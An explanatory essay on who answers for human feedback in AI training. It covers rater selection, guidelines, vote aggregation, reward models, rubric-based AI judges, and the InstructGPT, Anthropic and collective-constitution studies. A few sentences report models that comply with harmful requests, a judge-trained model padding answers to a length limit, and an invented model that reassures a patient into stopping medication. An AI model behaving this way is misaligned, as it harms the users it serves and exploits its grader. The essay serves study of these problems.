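# Accountability for human feedback in AI training: raters, vendors, guidelines, aggregation rules and the leaders who delegate

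## How human ratings become a training signal, and what it means to answer for them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. A language model that has only learned to predict text will reproduce whatever its training data contained, harmful or not. Developers therefore collect judgments about its answers and adjust it to give more of the answers that people rated well. Researchers popularised the method in its present form in 2017, and by 2023 it had become the main way to finetune large language models before release (Casper, Davies and colleagues, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). The method is practical because hardly anyone can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can compare two answers and say which they think is better.

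Raters are people whom developers pay to compare, score or write answers. Many work through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages raters for the developer. Other people write the guidelines, choose the rule for combining raters' judgments and decide when to release the model. If the model later gives harmful advice, all of these people have had some part in it, and it may be hard to say who should answer for it.

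### One comparison, from the guidelines to the model

In an invented case, a user writes that she feels well and asks whether she can stop taking her blood-pressure tablets. The model produces two answers. Answer A is short and friendly, and tells her that many people in her position manage without them. Answer B takes three paragraphs to tell her to see her doctor before she changes anything.

Before any rater sees this pair, the developer and the vendor have signed a contract and agreed on instructions that define "better". Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes these instructions as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. Suppose one line tells raters to prefer direct answers and mark down needless warnings. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that asking raters "Which best fits company policy?" calls for a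 different judgment than asking what most people would find offensive. Casper and colleagues called the choice of instructions a second layer of arbitrary choice, after the choice of raters, and in 2023 they knew of no public research into its effects. The reasoning behind the guidelines can be lost at this stage, because the rater receives a priority without the discussion that produced it or the objections a colleague may have raised.

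The vendor then hands out the work. Someone has to decide what qualifications raters need, whether they should resemble the wider population, and whether to remove a rater who keeps giving unexpected answers. Coyne finds that technical reports often justify such choices only in part or not at all. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers data in weekly batches and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Raters often earn a fee per example, which, as Casper and colleagues note, gives them a reason to cut corners. Training requires only the judgments, so the raters' identities can be lost at this stage.

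The rater in this case has the guidelines but no medical training. She picks A. The screen may let her say how strongly she prefers it. Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from early work on language models, that doesn't allow ties. In that early work, as in other projects, the developers reduced the rating to a binary signal before training, so a slight preference counted the same as a strong one. Her reasons are also lost unless the interface has a box for notes and someone uses it. Her choice also doesn't show that A was a good answer, since she picks the better of the answers on the screen and all of them may be wrong.

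Two more raters judge the same pair. One picks A, and the other, a former nurse, picks B. Under majority rule the label is A, and the nurse's dissent is lost. The developer could instead have recorded that two thirds of the raters preferred A, which would have kept her dissent in the data, but not her reasons for it. According to Coyne, the right choice depends on the raters' role. A developer can treat disagreement as noise if the raters stand in for its own staff, but if they are there to show what a community thinks, the split is part of what the developer set out to learn. If only one rater sees each pair, there is no vote, and the judgments are pooled at the next stage.

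That next stage is the reward model, a second model that engineers train on the comparisons so that it can score new answers. Casper and colleagues write each judgment as y = f(H, x, ε), where a human H looks at an example x and gives feedback y, with some random noise ε. Engineers then look for the reward model's parameters φ that minimise

L(D, φ) = Σ ℓ(r(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ(φ).

Here D is the set of judgments, r is the reward model's score, ℓ penalises each mismatch between the scores and the recorded feedback, and λ is a term that restrains the fit. For pairs of answers, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability that one answer beats the other. Casper and colleagues warn that this outline departs from reality in several ways. The outline contains a single H, which matters for responsibility because it treats three raters who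 disagreed, and perhaps thousands of others, as one imaginary person with consistent wishes.

Finally, engineers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They choose the size of the penalty and when to stop, and the company's leaders decide whether to release the result. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the preferences themselves, but people still make all the earlier choices. The model is now slightly more likely to reassure people about their tablets, and users can't tell from its answers that a nurse disagreed.

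### Rubrics, AI judges and users

In 2026, paid comparisons are one of several sources of feedback. Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of human data. He adds that nobody outside the companies knows what mix of human and AI judgments was used to train the latest models.

Much of the newer practice relies on rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output, and traces the idea to educational measurement. Experts, a language model, or both together can write the criteria. An AI judge, a language model that scores other models' answers, then checks each answer against the criteria.

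*Autorubric* (2026) describes a tiny experiment with 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria curated by experts. A Gemini model judged the answers, and its score served as the reward for training a small open model. The judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps, far less than a vendor contract, but that figure excludes the cost of the experts. Someone who writes a criterion also has more influence than a rater who compares two answers, because the criterion applies to every answer the judge scores against it.

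Mistakes in a criterion spread just as widely. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, reports that rubrics often leave gaps, combine separate qualities, reward the wrong direction or contain criteria that largely repeat each other. Repetition gives one quality extra weight, possibly without anyone having intended it.

Rubrics discard information as well. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge that could rate a criterion as fully satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. AI judges agreed less with one another, and with human experts, about the middle category, so the developers removed it. "Partially satisfied" then became a 0 for a desirable feature and a 1 for an undesirable one, the same score as if the fault were fully present. The developers argue that this removes noise and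 speeds up training, and it may well do both. But it also changes how strict the grading is, and the people who made that decision were not the ones judging the reports.

The choice of judge matters even when the rubric stays fixed. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with the same rubrics under five different AI judges. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the resulting models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, against 0.257 for the untrained model. The gap between judges was about as large as the gain from training under the weakest of them. One judge also produced a model that hit a 4,000-character limit in 97% of its answers on a sample of the test, compared with about 4% for the untrained model. When the researchers paired two judges and neutralised the roughly 5% of answers on which they differed most, the score rose to 0.347,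 so dropping disagreement helped by this measure. However, the scores came from an AI judge that was also one of the five used in training, and the experiment covered a single small model. It supports the narrower conclusion that whoever picks the judge is making a substantive choice.

Users also give feedback, by clicking thumbs up or down or by choosing between two answers. Lambert notes that some companies train on these clicks and others use them only to compare models. Users have no guidelines or contract, and may not know what their clicks are for. The developer still decides which users see the question, what the buttons offer and how much each click counts. Casper and colleagues add that data taken freely from users can be biased or deliberately poisoned.

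Replacing paid raters moves the human choice to the expert who writes the criteria, the engineer who picks the AI judge or the product team that designs the feedback button. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström and Methnani, 2024) treats human and AI feedback as one family of methods and argues that both capture too little of the complexity of human ethics.

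### Being responsible and being held to account

Responsibility and accountability are easily confused. A person is responsible for an outcome if she can fairly be blamed or credited for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most accounts of moral responsibility share at least three conditions. The person's action must be causally connected to the outcome, she must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences, and she must have been free to act otherwise.

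*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, a superior or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be informal, and someone other than the forum can impose them, but if none are possible, Bovens sees only a non-committal supply of information. By this definition, publishing its guidelines makes a company transparent but does not by itself make it accountable to anyone. Neither does asking the public for its views in advance, which Bovens counts as participation because accountability comes after the fact.

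The person who has to answer for a harm is not always the person who caused it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) observes that a corporate officer may have to answer for a harm she did not directly cause, because of her position, her ability to explain it or her company's capacity to pay. A rater may be partly responsible for a bad label without anyone outside the vendor ever asking her about it.

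The chain behind the blood-pressure answer contains a good deal of accountability in Bovens's sense. The vendor can question the rater's work and drop her from the pool. The developer can hold the vendor to its contract, and Lambert reports that some data companies delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. The rater answers to the vendor, and the vendor to the developer, for doing the work as ordered, but the user with the tablets is not a party to either relationship.

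What a rater should answer for also depends on her role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may then overrule them at will. They may provide evidence about facts or a community's beliefs, which the designers must weigh. Or they may have some authority of their own to decide how the system should behave. Coyne thinks a lone rater has no such authority, and that a group could gain it only if it were a random or representative sample and the designers had consented to follow it. A company that screens raters for agreement with its own staff therefore cannot fairly present the result as the public's decision.

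### The problem of many hands

Dennis Thompson's 1980 paper *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* describes what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He thought the usual remedies, which assign responsibility by rank or spread it over the whole group, distort the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to ask what each person had caused and willed. Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. She argued that when many people build a system, those whose acts most visibly led to a harm are often not those who made the decisions. The standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, three of whom died. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up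 of accident reports, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, find the problem worse in machine learning, where developers also build on models that other companies have trained.

Suppose the user stops taking her tablets and has a stroke. The rater can say that she didn't cause it, because the model's tendency to reassure users came from many labels and would have been the same without hers. The guideline writer can plead ignorance, since he was thinking of recipes and travel plans and never saw a question about medicine. The vendor's manager knew that her raters had no medical training, but says she wasn't free to act because the contract fixed the instructions and the deadline. Each says that a different condition for responsibility is missing. If every excuse held, no member of the group would be responsible for the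 outcome, which is what theorists call a responsibility void.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, gives grounds for doubting all three excuses. The rater's excuse amounts to saying that others would have done the same, but if that clears her, it clears each of them too, leaving nobody responsible. He also recommends describing the outcome more exactly. The rater may have done little to cause the model's general habit, but in a vote of two to one she helped cause this label. Ignorance excuses only those who were not negligent. The guideline writer had to foresee only that an instruction to cut warnings would sometimes cut a necessary one, not that it would affect this particular user. People who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked the choices they had. The manager could have asked for raters with medical training or told the developer that she had no such raters.

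Even so, Thompson accepts that the individuals' faults, added together, can still be much smaller than the harm. He therefore turns from the outcome to the design of the organisation. Those who had the knowledge and power to change a defective process, and did not, may be responsible for what it later produced. In this case, that means whoever could have kept the nurse's dissent from disappearing. Because past designers are often as numerous and as hard to find as anyone else, Thompson would name overseers in advance, with the specific duty of watching the structure and correcting it. They need to be independent and to know the organisation well, but he concedes that gaining this knowledge can undermine their independence, since much of it comes from colleagues inside the organisation.

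## InstructGPT: whose preferences forty contractors passed on

In March 2022 OpenAI described how it had turned GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports how the company hired about 40 contractors as raters, what it told them and how often they agreed. Their work had a large enough effect that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

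### How OpenAI chose and instructed its raters

OpenAI found the contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and Scale AI, a data vendor. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive passages, such as toxic, sexual or political text, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers measured how often these judgements matched their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored the replies from 1 to 7. OpenAI wanted a team that covered many groups but could not legally hire by demographic category, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech for. The researchers looked for 75% agreement with their own judgements and a writing score of 6, but they treated both as soft limits and made the final choice subjectively.

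Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters were under 35. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Nearly nine in ten thought the pay was fair, and all 19 agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do.

The contractors wrote example answers for a first round of training and then ranked answers that models had produced. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. Engineers then looked for the reward model's parameters θ that minimise

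loss(θ) = −[2 / K(K−1)] · E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))].

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the rater preferred in a pair, y_l is the other answer, r is the reward model's score, σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability, and E is an average over the data. The formula has no variable for the rater's identity. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a long ranking from counting for more than a short one.

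To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each. Where raters judged the same answers, they agreed 72.6% of the time. If that rate held across the data, a second rater would have chosen a different label in roughly one comparison in four, and most of these disagreements would have gone undetected. The rate is less alarming given that researchers on an earlier OpenAI project about summaries agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

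OpenAI also hired a separate group of contractors who took no screening test and produced no training data. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the screened raters, so nothing suggests that screening made raters more consistent. They also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened raters. This suggests that the result did not depend on the quirks of the 40 screened raters, although the second group came from the same vendors.

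The researchers changed the instructions during the project as they worked out what they wanted to measure, and they answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They told contractors producing the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations they reversed the order because, they explained, truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. They left the question of when a model should refuse a request to later work. The finished models usually did what users asked even if it could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps the models' greatest limitation. A contractor who ranked a useful but dangerous answer first in the training data was therefore following a priority that the researchers had set and published.

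The researchers were equally open about whose preferences the model followed. The contractors produced the data, but the researchers wrote that they were also aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to OpenAI's. They had written the instructions and settled the edge cases. Customers influenced the model too, because their prompts determined most of the questions that raters saw when ranking answers. OpenAI had admitted most of these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, so they were not typical users. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

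### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne distinguishes three roles a rater can have: extension (answering as the designers would), evidence and authority. Each role requires a different pipeline.

| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check the work | How to combine judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | What the company would want | Compare with the designers' own labels, or measure agreement among raters | One label per case; disagreement is noise |
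| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | What is true, as far as they know | Measure agreement among raters | One label is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | What the community would think | Neither of these checks fits | Record the share on each side |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | How the system should behave | Neither of these checks fits | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is one starting point |

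Agreement among raters is a good sign only if they are all judging the same thing. If one rater speaks for pensioners and another for students, they may disagree because each represents their group accurately. On questions of fact, if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong and they judge independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of raters grows. This mathematical argument doesn't support majority votes on raters' own preferences.

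Coyne assigns InstructGPT to the extension role, mainly because the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He also cites as evidence that they tested whether candidates for the contract work agreed with them. On that reading, it is no objection that a few dozen contractors did not represent the people who would use the model, because OpenAI had hired them to reproduce its own judgment.

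The extension role rules out the authority role and usually conflicts with the evidence role. Coyne allows an exception when the designers themselves want the model to follow the medical facts, because a rater who gets the facts right is then also doing what the designers want. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne borrows the example of a jury from the philosopher David Estlund. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

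He advises splitting the work by question. The company could decide the model's tone, since it has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. People with relevant knowledge would judge whether a drug dose is correct, the community would say what it finds offensive, and a representative group would decide whether the model should take sides in political disputes. For the blood-pressure tablets, the nurse's judgment would then count for more than the other two raters', or those raters would never see the question. OpenAI used a simpler safeguard and generally told contractors to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for.

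Coyne acknowledges that even after the work is split, someone must decide how to weigh accuracy against friendliness when the separate judgments are combined into a training signal. He suggests asking again which of the three roles suits that decision. The developer makes it unless they assign it to someone else.

### Crowdworkers who defined harm for themselves

A month after OpenAI's study, Anthropic published one that gave raters much more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted to test a training method without prescribing what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. They mostly let crowdworkers, people who take on small paid tasks online, interpret the words for themselves. The workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help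 and picked the more helpful and honest reply, while in others they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one.

Most of the workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for such tasks. The researchers identified the roughly 20 most productive workers, who had supplied about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. They did not screen the workers for agreement, and hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more closely checked dataset. But because about 20 people had supplied most of the data, the habits of two or three of them could affect a large share of it.

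The researchers later compared the workers' choices with their own and found only about 63% agreement, which they called poor. Chance alone would give 50% with two options. This would be a failure if the workers were meant to extend Anthropic's judgment. If they were meant to provide independent evidence, the disagreement could mean that they noticed things the researchers missed or that they were careless. At least some choices seem careless. Workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, despite a reminder that "lying isn't helpful". The researchers had not expected them to do much fact-checking.

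Coyne treats this study as an example of evidence, which is fair for the meanings of "helpful" and "harmless". But Anthropic decided to measure those two qualities, to include honesty under helpfulness and to keep the workers who wrote well. It also dropped every comparison in which a worker expressed the weakest available preference, and it counted the rest equally. The workers decided what counted as harmful, but they had little say in these other decisions.

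### Three ways to confuse the roles

Coyne describes three failures that follow when a developer mixes the roles without noticing or without saying so. He calls them self-defeat, fragmentation and misattribution.

A pipeline is self-defeating when one part undermines another, as when a developer recruits a wide range of people to learn about different kinds of harm and then averages away their disagreements. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* that people in different social positions notice different errors. A model can therefore give balanced answers even if each rater has a one-sided view, they argue, as long as the process lets all the different views affect the result.

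Coyne finds minor cases of self-defeat in both of the 2022 studies, though neither is clear-cut. OpenAI selected contractors for agreement with its researchers but also asked which groups' sensitivities they understood, apparently expecting them to know things the researchers did not. Coyne's own exception may cover this, since researchers who want a model to respect groups they know little about have good reason to hire people who know more. His example from Anthropic is a Slack channel where, he says, staff and workers discussed hard cases, so that the staff's opinions diluted the workers'. Bai and colleagues, however, say they used the channel to ensure fair pay and to hear about problems. If that was its only use, it is not an example of self-defeat.

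Fragmentation occurs when raters can't tell which role they have and each interprets it differently. Coyne quotes OpenAI's instruction to ensure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whose idea of harm to apply. But the instruction comes from the guidelines for the final evaluations, so it is weak evidence of how the raters understood their task while producing the training data.

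The rest of those guidelines illustrates his point better. Under the company's rule for trade-offs, truth and harmlessness usually come first, but raters can prefer a much more helpful answer if it is only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes are low. Raters must also judge which answer is more likely to harm a user, which is a question of fact. For borderline cases, they are asked which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. A conscientious rater could therefore move between company policy, evidence and personal taste within a single task.

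Yet everyone who answered OpenAI's survey found the instructions clear. Coyne thinks a rater may face the dilemma without being able to put it into words, which could explain this result, but the survey can't show whether he is right. A better test would be to give similar groups of raters the same answers with differently worded instructions and see whether their choices differed. Ouyang and colleagues asked for more research into the effects of instructions.

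Misattribution occurs when a company's public account of its raters does not match what they did. For example, a company might remove every rater who disagreed with its staff, then announce that the community decided what its model may say. If the model then causes harm, some of the blame seems to pass to the community, although the company made the decisions. Coyne compares this with "agency laundering", a term Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham used in 2019 for obscuring one's responsibility by attributing a decision to a process or to other people. Even if the decision was reasonable, misattribution is wrong because it makes it harder for others to find out who made it.

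OpenAI was open about whose choices shaped InstructGPT, though one may object to the arrangement. On its web page about the model, it said that InstructGPT followed the preferences of the labelers and of the researchers, who had guided the labelers through written instructions, feedback on examples and informal conversations. It also warned that none of this guaranteed alignment with any broader group.

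### Does deferring to raters shed responsibility?

According to Coyne, the extension role tends to leave responsibility entirely with the developer. The other two roles disperse some of it, because they give the developer grounds for not interfering with the raters' judgments. He sees an advantage in keeping responsibility with the developer, since otherwise there may be a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for the harm a system does. His claim is only partly true if it is taken to mean that developers who defer to raters have less to answer for.

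Suppose a developer hires 20 pharmacists to judge answers about medicines and always follows the majority. The majority approves a bad answer, and it harms a patient. If the developer checked the pharmacists' qualifications, asked a clear question and saw no warning signs, it has a good excuse for believing them, and they share responsibility for the error. But the developer also decided that pharmacists were the right experts, that nobody would review their votes and that the model was ready for release. It can be at fault for any of those decisions, because the votes are only evidence about what to believe, and the developer still has to decide what to do.

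Authority seems to offer a better excuse, because the developer has promised to follow decisions it may disagree with. But on Coyne's account, raters probably gain this authority only if the developer consents, and consenting is itself a choice. He compares this to a government setting up an independent agency. A parliament that lets a central bank set interest rates still chooses the bank's mandate, and can fairly be criticised for leaving a bad one in place.

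A developer that defers to others can lose some blame for individual judgments it had good reason to trust, but it remains responsible for choosing whom to trust, on what questions and with what safeguards. Making more people responsible does not necessarily reduce anyone's share, because responsibility is not a fixed amount divided among them.

Accountability is even harder to pass on, because crowdworkers face no public forum of the kind Bovens describes. They answer to the company that pays them, and the public cannot ask them why they considered one reply more harmful than another. It would also be unfair to treat them as legislators if nobody told them they were making rules for other people.

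The claim about extension needs a smaller correction, because raters still have some responsibility of their own. A contractor who ranks answers without reading them is to blame for that, even if the developer is responsible for the standard she should have applied. OpenAI also asked its contractors to use their best judgment where the guidelines did not settle a trade-off.

### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

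The contractors and crowdworkers of 2022 lacked authority in Coyne's sense, since no one had chosen them to represent a public. Anthropic later came closer to such representation in a joint experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers asked members of the public to write principles for a language model. The method builds on Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers by a constitution, a written list of principles that people have chosen.

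The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. The participants contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes through a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. They knew that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot, and in that respect it looked like an exercise of authority.

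However, the researchers kept many decisions for themselves. They excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They supplied 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing the constitution could not give the model the means to do so. Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that".

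They also chose the rule for selecting statements. An algorithm divided the participants into two opinion groups, A and B, according to their votes. Each statement s then received a score for group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s).

Each term is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They chose 95 to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution, so that the two constitutions would be comparable, and accepted that no threshold was uniquely correct.

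The rule can reject a statement that has more overall support than one it keeps. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. If 95% of A and 70% of B agree with a statement, about 87% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.665 and drops out. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and stays in. The rule therefore gives the smaller group protection, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) leaves out when it calls the process a kind of majority rule. This protection extends only to groups that the algorithm finds, so a minority scattered across both groups can still lose every vote.

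About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias than the other on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

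These results do not show that the model did what the public wanted. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far a model follows any particular principle in its constitution. The participants did not rank the principles, so the model had to resolve conflicts between them. Both models learned to be helpful from the same human feedback, which the participants did not influence. Even if Anthropic had promised to follow the participants' decisions, those decisions would have covered only part of what shaped the model.

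Anthropic's commercial Claude models used its existing constitution, which served as the comparison. The researchers trained a model on the public's constitution for the experiment. A successful experiment does not oblige a company to adopt the result, so the exercise fell short of the consent that authority requires. It is better as evidence of what a sample of Americans wanted than as an example of the public governing a model. Huang and colleagues guarded against agency laundering by listing their own decisions, so anyone who dislikes the outcome can see which choices were theirs. They also published anonymised data and the code used to create the constitution.

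OpenAI compared the public's views with its Model Spec, a document it had already written to set out how it wants its models to behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and adopted changes based on the disagreements. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, a third-party site, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility.

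On this description, the participants provided evidence and the company decided what to do about it. Their views could still affect a document in regular use, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. OpenAI's participants therefore had a more direct route into company policy than Anthropic's, but less control over the text. Changing the Spec also does not guarantee that the models will behave differently.

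OpenAI introduced the survey by saying that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. If OpenAI decides which proposals to accept, though, it still defines how its own models are meant to behave. It can honestly consult people and then make the decision itself, but it would be misattributing that decision if it later defended a disputed rule by saying the public had chosen it.

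### What outsiders can learn about raters

Outsiders can detect misattribution only if they know what the raters did. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published enough for readers to compare their selection methods, instructions and rates of agreement. Coyne's survey appeared in 2026, but the company projects with paid raters that he assigns to one of the three roles date from 2019 to 2022, so current practice may differ. Lambert likewise observes that outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI judgments trained the latest models.

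OpenAI first released its Model Spec in 2024 and presents it as a public reference that people can use to understand and criticise its approach. A document like this lets users object to a rule or notice that a model has broken it. To find out whether raters applied the company's judgment or their own, users would also need to know who the raters were, whether raters could lose their place for disagreeing with staff, and how many raters judged each answer.

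## Two public safety datasets: what raters decide when principles conflict

Outsiders rarely see raters' instructions, but when a developer publishes the raters' choices, anyone can look for patterns in them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) does this with two public datasets of safety comparisons. It uses the term "alignment discretion" for raters' latitude to decide which answer is better. A rater has little discretion when her instructions clearly favour one answer, but when the instructions conflict, she has to settle a question that the guideline writers left open.

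In their example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One answer tells her to see a doctor at once because she may have depression, diabetes or even a brain tumour. Another says that a doctor will quickly make her feel better. A third assures her that she is healthy and should get some sleep, and a fourth asks her questions first. Suppose raters are asked to value accuracy, referral to experts and reassurance. A rater who puts accuracy first could favour asking questions, one who puts referral first would favour sending her to a doctor, and one who puts reassurance first would favour telling her she is healthy. All three principles are reasonable, and the label does not record which one the rater put first.

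The first dataset, hh-rlhf, contains the choices of Anthropic crowdworkers, whom Bai and colleagues let define harm for themselves. Buyl and colleagues used 2,354 comparisons from its harmlessness portion. When they wrote, developers had trained more than 240 public models on hh-rlhf, so these workers' choices had influenced models well beyond Anthropic. For the second dataset, Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF, raters checked answers against 19 categories of harm and judged helpfulness and safety separately. One version adds a single overall preference. Buyl and colleagues' test set from this dataset had 16,422 comparisons.

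### Scoring one principle at a time

Neither dataset comes with a complete list of the principles behind it, so the researchers used the 21 statements that had started the public discussion in Collective Constitutional AI, such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible." For each principle and each pair of answers, they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to say which answer followed the principle better, or that neither did. They asked twice, swapping the order of the answers, and discarded the few cases in which the order changed the result.

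Each pair of answers then falls into one of three groups. There is consensus if at least one principle favours an answer and no principle favours the other. There is conflict if two principles favour different answers, and indifference if no principle favours either. In cases of conflict or indifference, the principles don't settle which answer is better, so the rater has to decide.

Let p_c be 1 if principle c favours the second answer, −1 if it favours the first and 0 if it favours neither. Let p_a record the choice of a rater or model a in the same way. Multiplying the two gives 1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. The first metric, discretion arbitrariness, is the share of consensus cases in which a chose the other answer:

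DA(a) = Pr(p_a × p_c = −1 for some c | consensus, p_a ≠ 0).

The second, principle supremacy, is the share of conflicts between two principles c and d in which a sided with c:

PS(c > d) = Pr(p_a × p_c = 1 | p_c × p_d = −1, p_a ≠ 0).

Ten invented comparisons with only two principles show how this works.

| Comparisons | Better on referral | Better on reassurance | Group | Rater's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
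| 1 to 3 | A | Neither | Consensus | A |
| 4 | A | A | Consensus | B |
| 5 to 7 | A | B | Conflict | A |
| 8 | A | B | Conflict | B |
| 9 and 10 | Neither | Neither | Indifference | A, then B |

The rater went against one consensus out of four, so her arbitrariness is 25%. She sided with referral in three of the four conflicts, so referral's supremacy over reassurance is 75%. The last two comparisons count towards neither figure.

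To rank all 21 principles, the researchers gave each a weight w, like a chess rating. They chose the weights so that σ(w_c − w_d) came as close as possible to the observed supremacies. As in the reward model's formula, σ turns a difference into a probability. In the invented example, a difference of about 1.1 gives the required 75%.

The third metric, discretion discrepancy, is the share of pairs of principles that appear in opposite order in two rankings, with a correction for ties. If the rater ranks accuracy above referral and referral above reassurance, and a model swaps only the first two, one pair in three is reversed and the discrepancy is 33%. With 21 principles there are 210 pairs.

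### How often the raters went against the principles

Many comparisons in both datasets involved conflict or indifference. Each of the 21 principles was irrelevant to more than half of the comparisons. Adding principles reduces indifference but tends to create new conflicts, so it may not help a guideline writer. More specific principles conflict less but apply to fewer cases.

The table gives the main results. Someone who tossed a coin would go against the consensus about half the time.

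| Who or what chose | Against consensus, hh-rlhf | Against consensus, PKU | Discrepancy with raters, hh-rlhf | Discrepancy with raters, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral 7B reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
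| Mistral 7B before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral 7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |

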